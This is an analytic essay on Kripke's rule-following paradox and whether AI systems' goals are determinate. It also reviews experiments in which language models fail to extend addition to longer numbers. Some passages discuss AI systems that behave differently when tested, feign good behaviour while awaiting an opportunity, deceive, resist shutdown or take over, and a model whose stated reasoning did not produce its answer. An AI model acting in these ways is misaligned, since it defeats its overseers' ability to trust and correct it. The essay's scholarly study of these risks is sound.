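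The argument also works only for someone who already knows that she is thinking. A language model can print every sentence of "Retreat from People", but by Ross's own account this would prove nothing about the model, because it would only be simulating the argument.

### Feser and Dillard

Feser argues that Kripke's sceptic does not also refute premise 1, although the sceptic questions inner facts as well as physical ones. He says Kripke's arguments apply to sensations and mental images, which followers of Aristotle have always considered bodily, but not to concepts. For example, our mental images of a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002 look the same, yet we clearly understand the difference.

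Feser also distinguishes concepts from other signs. Smoke is a sign of fire and a striped pole is a sign of a barber's shop, but both exist independently of their meaning and could have meant something else or nothing. A concept, he says, is nothing apart from its meaning, so the sceptic can't first identify the concept and then ask what it means. Feser argues that some signs must be like this, because if every sign depended on another for its meaning, the chain would never end.

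This is a version of the view that meaning plus by "+" is a basic state, which Kripke called "desperate". Feser's argument about the chain gives it some independent support. But a follower of Wittgenstein would end the chain with what people have learned to do with a sign, and would see no need for a sign that interprets itself. Feser also doesn't explain how a person comes to have the concept of plus rather than quus. He thinks the demand for such an explanation wrongly assumes that meaning must consist of something else.

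In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), the philosopher Peter Dillard concludes that Ross's argument fails to show that thinking is immaterial. According to Feser, one of Dillard's objections is that computer circuits have definite functions. An and-gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, while an or-gate outputs 1 when either is. Feser replies, using Kripke's point about malfunction, that a broken or-gate might behave just like an and-gate.

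Dillard's later objection is better. In mitosis, a cell's nucleus divides and each new nucleus gets a copy of the chromosomes. Dillard invents "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for the first $10^n$ divisions and produces quite different chromosomes after that. Every division so far fits both descriptions. Yet cells do undergo mitosis, and nobody thinks this makes mitosis immaterial.

Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that the example is irrelevant because cells don't mean anything by dividing. This reply seems weak, because Ross's reason for premise 2, that every physical process fits rival functions, has nothing to do with meaning. If a cell can definitely be undergoing mitosis despite the rival function, Ross needs another reason why a brain can't definitely be adding.

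Ross's paper begins to draw a distinction between material structure and abstract function. He accepts that benzene rings and carbon crystals are real physical structures, but he thinks the matter they are made of is part of what they are. Addition, by contrast, is the same whatever does it. So a cell could have a definite material structure without being a definite case of any abstract function. This distinction helps only if adding is abstract in a way that no arrangement of matter could be, which is close to what Ross set out to prove.

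Dillard also suggests, following Quine, that people count as adding or reasoning well as long as what they say doesn't make others stare. Feser gives good counterexamples. Beginners stare at the valid argument "If the sky is green, water is flammable; the sky is green; so water is flammable", but nod at the invalid argument "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining". The sceptic can also ask what a stare means.

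Finally, Dillard objects that if thought is immaterial and we observe only people's bodies, we can't know what anyone else is thinking. Feser fairly replies that knowing other minds is a problem for everybody. But Ross's view is still of limited use to someone studying a network. It offers no behavioural test for real adding, so the only ground it gives for denying that a network adds is that the network is wholly physical.

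### Searle and the rabbit

John Searle was equally confident that human thought is determinate, but he considered it biological. His essay *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (Searle, 2010; first published in 1987) begins with Quine's behaviourism, which takes into account only what speakers are disposed to say. On that basis, nothing distinguishes meaning a rabbit from meaning an undetached rabbit-part or a "rabbit stage", which is a short stretch of a rabbit's life. There should then be no difference even when Searle uses the words himself, but he knows that there is one. In the introduction to his collection *Consciousness and Language* (Searle, 2002), he therefore treats Quine's argument as a *reductio ad absurdum* of behaviourism, meaning that it shows behaviourism to be false by drawing an absurd conclusion from it.

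Searle adds that if Quine were right, we couldn't even understand his thesis, because we would hear no real difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". In *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Gregory answers that we can distinguish the expressions without giving either a fixed meaning. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" must also change her translations of plurals and of words for sameness. Gregory imagines two linguists talking to the same villager, each using a different translation manual. The conversation goes well, and afterwards one linguist thinks it was about religion and the other that it was about particle physics.

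Gregory thinks Searle's certainty comes from looking inward and finding only his own disposition to take English at face value. A hunter who is told to spear some rabbits for a feast throws his spear without asking whether to spear rabbits or rabbit stages. People could translate English into English in some perverse way, but it would waste time, so they don't, and they come to believe that their words have fixed meanings.

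Hossein Khani proposes another explanation, taken from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. We say "she means rabbits" on the evidence of her behaviour, but we say "I mean rabbits" without relying on evidence. People learn both uses when they master the language, and they accept by default what others say about their own meaning. This practice could exist even if no fact settled what "rabbits" meant.

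These replies explain why Searle would feel certain even if Quine were right, but they don't show that Quine is right. Someone who is surer that they mean rabbits than that behaviourism is true can reasonably side with Searle. Even so, refuting Quine isn't enough to answer Kripke's sceptic, who lets Searle cite any inner fact and asks which one makes "rabbit" mean rabbits. Searle's certainty may be a reason to think that such a fact exists, but it doesn't identify it.

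Searle denies parity between people and programs, while Ross denies it between people and anything wholly physical. Searle argues that a computer simulation of thinking doesn't think, just as a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. On this view, a language model running on ordinary chips presumably has no goals of its own. But Searle regards the brain as a machine, and he sees no reason in principle why people couldn't build a conscious machine from nonbiological materials. It would need whatever powers the brain uses to cause consciousness, just as an aeroplane needs the power to overcome gravity but doesn't need feathers.

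### Experience with content built in

Phenomenal intentionality is content that a mental state is said to have because of what it is like to be in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a family of theories on which all other mental content derives at least partly from this kind. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, two of the idea's main defenders, give the example of hearing "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who visit and then as one about going to see them. The sound is the same, but they say the experience changes. They think desires have distinctive experiences too.

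Defenders of phenomenal intentionality reject Kripke's comparison of the experience of meaning something to a headache. They say it is more like seeing a red pen on a table, an experience that presents the redness as belonging to a thing in a certain place without first needing interpretation. Likewise, they say, thinking that there is a rabbit feels different from thinking that there is a collection of undetached rabbit parts, and this difference settles which thought a person is having.

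The main argument for this view is by elimination. People have determinate thoughts, but the physical facts don't determine what those thoughts are, as Quine and Kripke showed. The only other candidate is the special experience of thinking, so that experience must determine them.

In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz considers this argument inadequate. Its defenders haven't shown that every physicalist theory of content fails. They also neglect ordinary sensory experience, which might be enough to make thought determinate when combined with the way people's minds work. To rule this out, they would have to show that a community exactly like ours in its brains, behaviour and sensations, but without the special experience of thinking, would have much less determinate thoughts. Pautz is sympathetic to theories that start from consciousness, but he thinks sensory experience is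 the source of all determinate content.

Plus and quus create a more basic difficulty. We can define a series of quus-like functions that each depart from addition at a different number, all too large for anyone to compute with. The thought that two plus two is four differs in content from the corresponding thought about each of these functions. If experience settles which of these thoughts a woman is having, each must feel different, even though she does the same working and pictures the same numerals. Most people who attend to their own thinking will probably find no such differences. Galen Strawson, another defender, answers "It just can" when he asks how experience could make content determinate.

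A defender might say that thinking of quus, unlike thinking of plus, involves thinking of an exception. This is true of people who learned about quus from Kripke. But someone whose basic notion was quus would not think of it as plus with an exception, any more than we think of plus as quus with an exception. There may still be a difference in experience that nobody notices, but the main reason to believe in it is that the theory requires it.

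If the theory is true, it matters greatly whether a machine is conscious. Horgan and Tienson hold that any creature that has the experience of believing something thereby believes it, even if its other experiences are quite unlike ours. This should apply to a conscious network, so its goals could be as determinate as a person's, whereas an unconscious network would have only the purposes that people gave it. Feser would disagree, because he thinks sensation is bodily, and that a machine that felt pain would still be unable to add. Developers of a conscious network would also face a severe form of worry (b), because they would need to know what its experiences were like before they could tell what it wanted.

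### From "plus" to "fairness"

These arguments all concern things such as sums and rabbits. Their defenders need a further step to show that human values are determinate, and they seldom take it. Ross comes closest, though he admits that his conclusion is "harder to make cogent" for thinking in general, including wanting and intending. He argues that every want has a general form, because someone else might have wanted the same thing. He adds that an assertion can't be halfway between asserting and something else.

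That may be right about the wanting, but it leaves open what the person wants. The woman definitely hopes to live near the sea, but it is unsettled whether the flat would count. Similarly, Feser says that when he thinks about law, there is no question that he is thinking about law. But he could be certain of that even if nothing settled whether a rule that everyone has ignored for two centuries is still law. Feser himself notes that a vague expression points to a range of meanings rather than a single one, and Searle claims only that mental states have "more or less definite" content.

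Defenders of phenomenal intentionality must also explain how people keep their values while they are asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several ways to extend the theory to such states. For example, a lasting commitment to fairness might be a disposition to have conscious thoughts about fairness, or it might get its content from its connections to those thoughts. But the sceptic's earlier question about how dispositions and connections could determine content applies to these proposals too.

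There is still a good case that "fairness" and "welfare" are determinate. Two people who argue about whether a tax is fair usually believe they disagree about one thing. If "fair" had no definite content, each might be right in his own sense, and they would have nothing to argue about. Their question can have an answer even if they never agree on it, just as most sums have answers that nobody has worked out. A moral realist could add that "fairness" refers to something real that people only partly understand, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. Some cases are also clear. Marking a student down because of her surname is unfair, and nobody thinks it will become fair at some later date.

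The case against begins with the comparison to sums. A sum that nobody has done has an answer because two short rules fix it: adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding one more makes the result one larger. "Fairness" has no such rules. Suppose a brother and sister inherit their mother's house. The sister gave up ten years of work to look after their mother, and the brother is much poorer. They could share the house equally, give more to the sister for her care, or give more to the brother for his need. Each division is fair in a familiar sense, and the siblings might agree on every fact and still find nothing in their idea of fairness that decides between the three. Similarly, if a lifelong vegetarian with dementia now asks for ham and enjoys it, it isn't clear that our concept of welfare settles whether giving it to her is good for her.

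Ross's self-refutation argument doesn't show that human values are determinate. To say that addition has no definite form, one arguably has to grasp addition exactly. But we can say that fairness has no exact content while using "fairness" inexactly, just as we can say that "bald" is vague without first choosing a number of hairs. The realist's comparison with water is also doubtful, because all samples of water share a hidden structure, and it is much less clear that all cases of unfairness do.

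The first argument seems stronger for the plain examples and the second for the contested ones. If Ross or Searle is right about human thought, then people who value fairness do not value some deviant substitute that permits marking students down by surname from next Tuesday. If networks lack determinate thoughts, that would be a real difference between them and people. But someone who tells an assistant to divide the house fairly might have a definite thought about fairness that still might not settle how much the sister should get.

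## The view that people and networks differ in training, correction and access

Someone can grant that the sceptic's argument applies equally to people and networks, and still trust people's aims more because of ordinary facts about how each came to have them. Ross and Searle instead looked for the difference between people and machines in the nature of thought. Hardly anyone suspects that a neighbour wants to be honest only until he turns sixty. Other people have corrected him since he was two, and he has the same kind of brain as the rest of us, shaped by a long history of selection. A network has been trained differently, but its developers can inspect its internals and run it again, which nobody can do with the neighbour.

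These differences bear on worry (b), that an agent's goal is hidden from us, and worry (c), that the agent will do harm in new cases. They are not meant to answer worry (a), that no fact determines what an agent wants.

### Correction by other people

Kripke answers the sceptic with a response he found in Wittgenstein. He concedes that no fact about the woman by herself makes it true that she means plus, but she lives among other people. They say she means addition as long as her answers mostly agree with theirs, and if she answers 5 to 68 + 57, they tell her she has made a mistake. This practice gives the word "mistake" a use, which her dispositions alone could not.

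A Wittgensteinian approach to AI alignment extends the idea to all instructions. No instruction fully determines how to carry it out, so people would be badly aligned with one another too if shared training didn't lead them to respond in similar ways. People could even obey the order "leave the room and don't leave the room" if they had learned to respond by staying in their chairs and letting their minds wander. Their agreement depends on a common culture, on smaller groups within it such as professions, and on the habits of individuals within those groups.

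On this approach, more exact instructions help a machine only up to a point. Developers should also train it the way people are trained, with many examples of different people following instructions in different settings and with verdicts on its own attempts. The trainers should say only whether an attempt was satisfactory, since the machine would have to interpret any explanation too. Even then, some cases will be new to everybody. Suppose a chess player with one minute to move knocks over several pieces and spends twenty seconds putting them back. If nobody has faced this before, the practice doesn't yet settle whether those seconds count, but people can argue about it and make a ruling.

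Companies already train assistants in roughly this way. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the usual sequence. A network first learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers then use human reviewers' judgments of its answers to train a second network, the reward model, which scores further answers in the reviewers' place. Much of an assistant's correction therefore comes from a network that imitates people. This weakens the comparison with a child, because the reward model may have learned a deviant version of the reviewers' standard. If it agrees with them about recipes and dripping taps but not about restaurants, the assistant will learn the reward model's version.

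People also continue to be corrected for longer. Someone who talks a friend into a ruinous investment may hear about it for years. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that engineers sometimes train a system until it performs well enough and then leave it fixed. A user's complaint can change the rest of a conversation with such a system, but the network stays the same unless the company uses the complaint to train a later version. Companies could change this current practice, though.

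In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that no amount of feedback would let a language model take part in the practice by which people hold each other to what they say. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who compares conversation to scorekeeping, in which speakers keep track of what each is committed to and entitled to say. If a doctor tells a patient that a drug is safe, the patient can ask for her reasons, and she may lose his trust or her licence if she is wrong. Fenoglio holds that when a language model produces the same sentence, only people decide whether it is correct, only people answer for the consequences, and the sentence has no standing in the conversation until somebody takes it up. He thinks this remains true of more capable models, although their capability makes it easier to forget.

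Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could prove him wrong, because he thinks the speaker's position in the practice is what counts. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. This makes his view hard to refute, but it also limits what we can learn from it about goals. Adults correct small children long before holding them responsible for anything, and that correction is a large part of how children come to mean addition by "plus". Fenoglio also relies on Kripke's point that no fact about an isolated system determines how it ought to continue. But the same is true of an isolated person, and an assistant with millions of users is hardly isolated.

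*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Its artificial agents started without language and were rewarded only through a task that required coordination. They came to use signals in regular ways, such as a particular token for an agent's own state. The paper argues that the reward supplies the shared practice, since it provides a public test of correct use. The experiment shows that a convention can arise without anyone stating it. But the agents don't hold one another to the convention, and all their signals so far also fit deviant conventions.

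Perhaps a network can join the practice more easily, just by using the community's words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, who has read a line about the mathematician Peano and wrongly believes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Luke is still talking about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano himself. Ants that happened to crawl in the shape of the name would not be talking about Peano, because they lack this link. A language model trained on the line that Luke read seems to have the same link as Luke.

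*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Kripke himself, someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making it trivial to belong to a linguistic community, and calls for experiments on whether models can defer to human speakers. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help people answer the sceptic. An intention to defer has content, so the sceptic can ask what makes it an intention to defer to other speakers rather than to defer to them only until next Tuesday.

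Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about words. If they are right, "help the user" in an assistant's written plan may be about helping the user, but it doesn't follow that the plan guides what the assistant does next. Similarly, a politician's statement "I want to serve the public" is about public service even if he actually wants something else.

### What people find natural

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who learns to write the even numbers and, on reaching 1,000, continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Very few people are like this, so teachers need only a handful of examples.

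Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, holds that people with the same general cognitive equipment and the same training in arithmetic will mean the same thing by "plus". If so, we have no reason to suspect that a neighbour means quus, since his brain and schooling are like ours. A network doesn't have a human brain, so we can't assume that it will continue a pattern in the way we find natural. Carlsmith mentions that image classifiers misclassify certain specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, which suggests that they recognise cats by something other than what we use.

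A common nature doesn't prove that people mean plus, because they might all mean quus. Millikan replies that "plus" would then mean quus, and it would still be true to say "we all mean plus". If everybody deviated in the same way, we would all answer 5 and nobody would notice or mind. Deviation causes trouble when one party relies on another whose rule differs from its own.

The obvious reply is that networks learn from human text, and so pick up human ways of applying concepts. In Carlsmith's version of this reply, a model has already had to learn what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" before developers start training it to be either. He thinks this makes it more likely that human concepts will shape its motives, though he grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

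It is unclear how much text can pass on. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adapts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself without either noticing. Yet the octopus doesn't know what the signals stand for, so it seems not to mean anything by "coconut".

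The paper argues that giving the octopus a body more like ours, with experience of picking up coconuts, would not explain how its words refer to coconuts. Linking a word to the look or feel of a coconut only links one inner representation to another, and we would still have to explain what connects either of them to coconuts. If that is right, shared biology matters because it makes people's continuations similar, but it doesn't settle what their thoughts are about.

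The argument from biology is also much stronger for arithmetic than for values. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6 in the same way, but a brother and sister with very similar brains may have quite different ideas about how to divide their mother's house. A network's lack of a human brain shows only that it might apply a rule differently from us. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* argues that patterns of use can explain a model's success near its training but not why its words should keep their meaning far from it. Experiments can measure how often networks do depart from human rules.

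### Two histories of selection

Millikan thinks selection history answers Kripke's sceptic. She argues that human intentions are biological purposes, and that these come from the effects selection favoured, as the heart's purpose does.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off to intercept passing females. Suppose a target's image is $\theta$ degrees from the centre of his retina and is moving across it at $\omega$ degrees per second. He then makes a turn of

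$$\theta - \frac{\omega}{10} \pm 180^\circ$$

For an image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, the rule gives a turn of 130 degrees. Suppose that no female has ever flown past with her image moving clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase in history then also fits the "quoverfly rule", which is the same except that the male stays where he is when the image moves clockwise at those speeds.

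Millikan replies that no hoverfly ever caught a female *because* his behaviour fitted the quoverfly rule. The exception contributes nothing to the explanation. In the same way, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

Millikan's account also allows for mistakes. Male hoverflies chase pebbles and distant birds, and a theory based only on their dispositions would have to include pebbles in the rule. Millikan counts these chases as failures, because only catching females helped the mechanism to spread. Her account also allows for new purposes. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding anything that tastes like soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before, and even if an infection actually caused its illness. She thinks people acquire the purpose of adding in a similar way, from general learning mechanisms and arithmetic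 lessons.

Millikan's answer to Kripke is a serious one, but she has to assume that the quoverfly rule really is the ordinary rule with a complication added. She admits that this depends on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. That is close to Lewis's appeal to naturalness, so anyone who rejected his answer will probably reject hers. She also leaves it to psychologists to explain how lessons with small numbers give a child the purpose of adding large ones.

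If selection gives hoverflies determinate purposes, training may do the same for networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the pressure to reduce error gives functions to a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), much as natural selection gives functions to organs. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares a network's random starting weights to the variation in a population. In this comparison, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error, acts as a strong and highly directed form of selection.

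Butlin accepts that training can create functions but denies that every function comes with a goal. A heart, for example, has a function but no goal. He says the same of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on labelled pictures. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could never learn to give an answer in order to influence what followed.

DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games, was in a different position. It saw the screen and the score, and a move that earned nothing at once might lead to a place where points were available. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, DQN kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to come. After each move it adjusted the estimate in the direction of

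$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the action that looks best there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the new situation looks better than expected, the move that led to it gains some of the credit, and over many games the credit passes back to earlier and earlier moves. DQN therefore comes to make moves because of what they lead to. For Butlin, that is what gives it a goal.

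He accepts that, on his view, two systems with identical dispositions can differ in whether they have a goal. Engineers could train another network to copy every move DQN makes by showing it the right move for each screen. The copy would behave exactly as DQN does but would have no goal, because nothing in its training responded to the results of the moves.

By this test, a language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals. Assistants also trained with reinforcement learning are better candidates for having them, because each word they write becomes part of their next input and the reward can depend on the whole answer. Butlin wrote in 2022, when companies relied on such training much less than they do now.

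But even if an assistant trained on ratings does have a goal, we still have to identify it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* applies his account to language models. Helping users and winning high ratings both seem to qualify, as they did on Dennett's account. The answers helped people, so the raters approved, so training kept the disposition. Likewise, the hoverfly's turn leads him to catch a female, and catching her leads to offspring. In both cases, we can't tell from the history alone which outcome is the goal when one occurs without the other. One could argue that the assistant's goal is high ratings because the adjustments responded only to the score, or that it is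 helping users because that explains why the score was high.

Training has some advantages over natural selection in fixing purposes. Its objective is a written formula, and developers can keep every example they used. Millikan has to *suppose* that no female hoverfly ever flew past at a certain speed, but developers can search their records to see whether training included any case where two rules differ. Carlsmith adds that natural selection could not have aimed people directly at having as many descendants as possible, because until recently nobody had that concept. Training, by contrast, can work on a network that already represents helpfulness.

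Human purposes, however, had to succeed in the world. A parent's care for a baby had to keep the baby alive, and there was no rater in between who could be fooled by a convincing show of care. A lifetime of learning then continued the process. Evolution and upbringing seem to tie people to many things beyond themselves, though more loosely than training ties a network to its score. A developer who wants an assistant to care about its users may not be reassured by a firmer tie to a score.

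History can also do little about worry (c). Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have no history of learning. Presumably it would still behave exactly as the adult would have.

### Reading the weights and rerunning the copies

Networks are easier to examine than people. Developers can read every number in a network, keep a record of its training and run as many copies as they can afford. They could present the restaurant plan in ten thousand wordings, some from excited users and some from worried ones, and give each wording to a fresh copy that has no memory of the others. A human financial adviser would remember the earlier wordings and soon lose patience.

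Running many copies of an assistant on the same case shows researchers what it does in that case, or at least how often it gives each answer, since many assistants choose their words partly at random. If nine thousand copies praise the menu in a restaurant plan and ignore the rent, researchers can see the problem without a theory of content. They can also change one detail at a time. If the praise disappears when the user sounds sad, or when researchers retrain the network without the ratings that favoured flattery, they have learned something about what produces it. We can seldom learn as much about why a person flatters us.

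The tests are still finite, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as in Byrnes's example of the system that wants blackness. But the sceptic's point would hold even with unlimited testing. Perfect records of a network only put developers in the position he already granted to the woman doing the sum. They can establish that the assistant praised the menu and which numbers produced the praise, but he will still ask what makes the praise a mistake or a success.

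Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the activity inside a network represents, has only partly succeeded. Fenoglio describes an experiment in which the researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and checked whether this changed what the model reported about its own state. The model had a limited ability to report such changes, which was highly unreliable and depended on context. In other studies Fenoglio cites, models trained to have a particular tendency could describe it when asked. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find representations inside current systems that people can understand, but he warns of a serious selection effect. Presumably, researchers are more likely to notice and report patterns they recognise. So developers can now identify and alter some of what a network represents, but they can't yet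 read off a list of its goals.

### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

If a network's training is so unlike a person's upbringing, its motives may be strange too. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith asks how much that matters. He calls motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, so a machine that wanted paperclips, exactly as we understand paperclips, would count even though no person has such a goal. He wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic and speaks only for himself in it.

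He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour in training. They think a mind with a huge mix of preferences is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, which it could always satisfy slightly better with a little more matter and energy. Like the critics who cite contraception, they compare training to natural selection. They argue that a superintelligent system would have so many new options that it would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, and that what it most wanted there would be worthless to us.

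Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will be alien. He is less alarmed because he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power, rather than systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see pursued without limit. He thinks the first aim tolerates more error.

His main example works much like plus and quus. One AI system cares about honesty, which helps stop it from seizing power. Another cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it somewhere. The second system may still be safe, because schmonesty may also agree with honesty in every case where a lie would be disastrous. People's concepts differ in this way too. Bob and Sally might disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act was honest, and we could still trust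 both with a secret.

A deviant rule is therefore harmless if it deviates only in cases that don't matter. Carlsmith assumes that there is a fact about which concept a system has, but his argument doesn't seem to need that assumption. If nothing settled whether a system cared about honesty or schmonesty, the system would be just as safe, provided that both required the same conduct in the cases that mattered.

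He also distinguishes recognising something from maximising it. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat can sort new photographs well enough, but a search for the image that best fits that concept might produce something bizarre. Goals for the long-term future are like the search. Honesty is usually more like the sorting, since an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing she could say.

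This distinction is helpful, but it is least reliable in the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose a capable system is trying to make as much money as it can and rules out any plan that it classes as dishonest. If lying is profitable, its search will tend to find plans that are dishonest by our standards but "schmonest" by its own, even though nobody asked it to maximise schmonesty. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and points out that it would also arise for a system with perfectly human concepts. But if the system's concept differs from ours, its search can presumably find more dishonest plans that the system doesn't rule out.

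He has further reasons to think a strange, ambitious drive need not lead to a takeover. The system might have stronger motives against taking over, or might expect to fail. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume a system so powerful that taking over would have almost no downside for it. He is mainly concerned with less powerful systems, whose options developers can still restrict, and he hopes these could help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

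He also thinks that people should learn from AI systems' good behaviour as well as their bad behaviour. If a chatbot's strange outburst is evidence that alignment is hard, then chatbots' good behaviour in many new situations is evidence that it is easier. In the incidents of deception and resistance to shutdown he knew of at the time, the systems mostly seemed to be pursuing goals that people could understand, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a system going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he added that this could change fast.

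That evidence counts against the claim that alien motives must fail as soon as they leave the training data. It is weaker evidence about a system that behaves well because it is waiting for an opportunity, and Carlsmith says he is very worried about such systems. He also doesn't accept that developers must move a system from safe to dangerous situations without knowing how it will behave. They could make it more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it at that level of ability before trusting it in more dangerous situations. He still calls it "an extremely scary situation" if powerful systems turn out to have alien motives by default, and he wants developers to find another way of building AI before they reach superintelligence.

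## Evidence on how people and networks extend rules to new cases

A rule that differs slightly from the intended one does harm only if it differs in cases that matter, so it helps to know how often networks deviate from the intended rule and whether people deviate less. Researchers can measure this by teaching people and networks a rule through a limited set of examples, testing them on cases outside that set, and comparing their answers with the intended rule.

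### Adding longer numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Niyar Barman, Omar Naim and Nicholas Asher compare a network's training examples to the sums that Kripke's adder has already done. Following Kripke's sceptic, they argue that doing well on questions much like the training examples only adds a few more correct answers to a finite record, so it doesn't establish that the model has learned the rule. They propose testing the same rule on questions that are steadily less like the training examples. Addition suits this, because extra digits make a sum longer without changing how to do it. They expect a system that has learned to add to get gradually worse as the numbers get longer, and a system that has learned something narrower to fail suddenly.

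They took six small language models, with between about 125 million and 7 billion weights, and trained each on 50,000 sums up to a certain length. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Four of the models learned their training range fairly well and then failed just outside it:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at those lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
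|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

The other two, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only about a third of the sums right even at the lengths they had practised.

Several remedies helped. Labelling each digit with its column (ones, tens and so on) raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0% to 72.85% on sums one or two digits longer than those in training, and to 34.20% on sums three or four digits longer. Another method gave Llama-3.2-1B extra numerical information during training. A simple probe could then read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal activity 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7%, but the model's own accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

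Barman and colleagues also gave an explicit rule to Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. They asked it whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer at the first exception. These instructions improved its accuracy on short and medium-length sequences, but not on long ones. Small networks that learned to write out each intermediate step handled longer sequences than networks that learned only the answers, but they also failed when the sequences became long enough.

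Barman and colleagues write that accuracy will collapse on longer inputs "as the plus/quus problem predicts". This seems wrong, because Kripke's argument doesn't imply that a model will fail, and it would apply equally to a model that added perfectly up to a million digits. The collapse is an ordinary fact about what these models learned. Part of it may come from trouble representing long numbers rather than trouble adding them, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the two.

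### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Their other main tests used ten ready-made models with no special training in arithmetic. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion weights, and seven had 8 billion or fewer.

One test measured abstraction, the ability to find a general rule in a particular case. In one problem, Janet's farm produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as a formula, $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply its formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets some aside and sells the others. Across 214 pairs of problems, Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the second problems when asked directly and 86.9% when using its own formula. When the largest number in each problem had thirteen digits, its accuracy with the formula fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although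 it still wrote a correct formula more than 85% of the time.

So the models often found the right rule but got the answer wrong. Much of the difficulty seems to come from calculating with huge numbers. Qwen3-32B did hardly any better, at 45.3%, when the researchers labelled the quantities and asked for the answer without using a formula.

Another test measured recursion, which means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output. The prompt broke column addition into small steps and told the model to record each one. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90% of five-digit problems and 39% of 35-digit problems, while Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%. But only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, its recorded steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

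The model evidently reached that answer by a different method from the one it wrote down. This makes a network's behaviour harder to predict, because a right answer and a stated method are weak evidence that the method produced the answer.

These results don't show the limits of the strongest AI systems. The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' option to reason at length before answering, and the models had no calculator. There was also no human comparison group, and most people would make mistakes in a 35-digit sum, especially without paper.

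In 2026 AI systems also produced mathematical proofs that computers checked step by step. A checking program rejects a proof if any inference breaks the rules, so a long proof that passes contains many correct applications of rules to new material. A system can also use the checker to discard its failed attempts. The proofs therefore show what strong systems can do with reliable correction, whereas Barman and colleagues tested weaker systems working on their own.

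### A coin and a minefield

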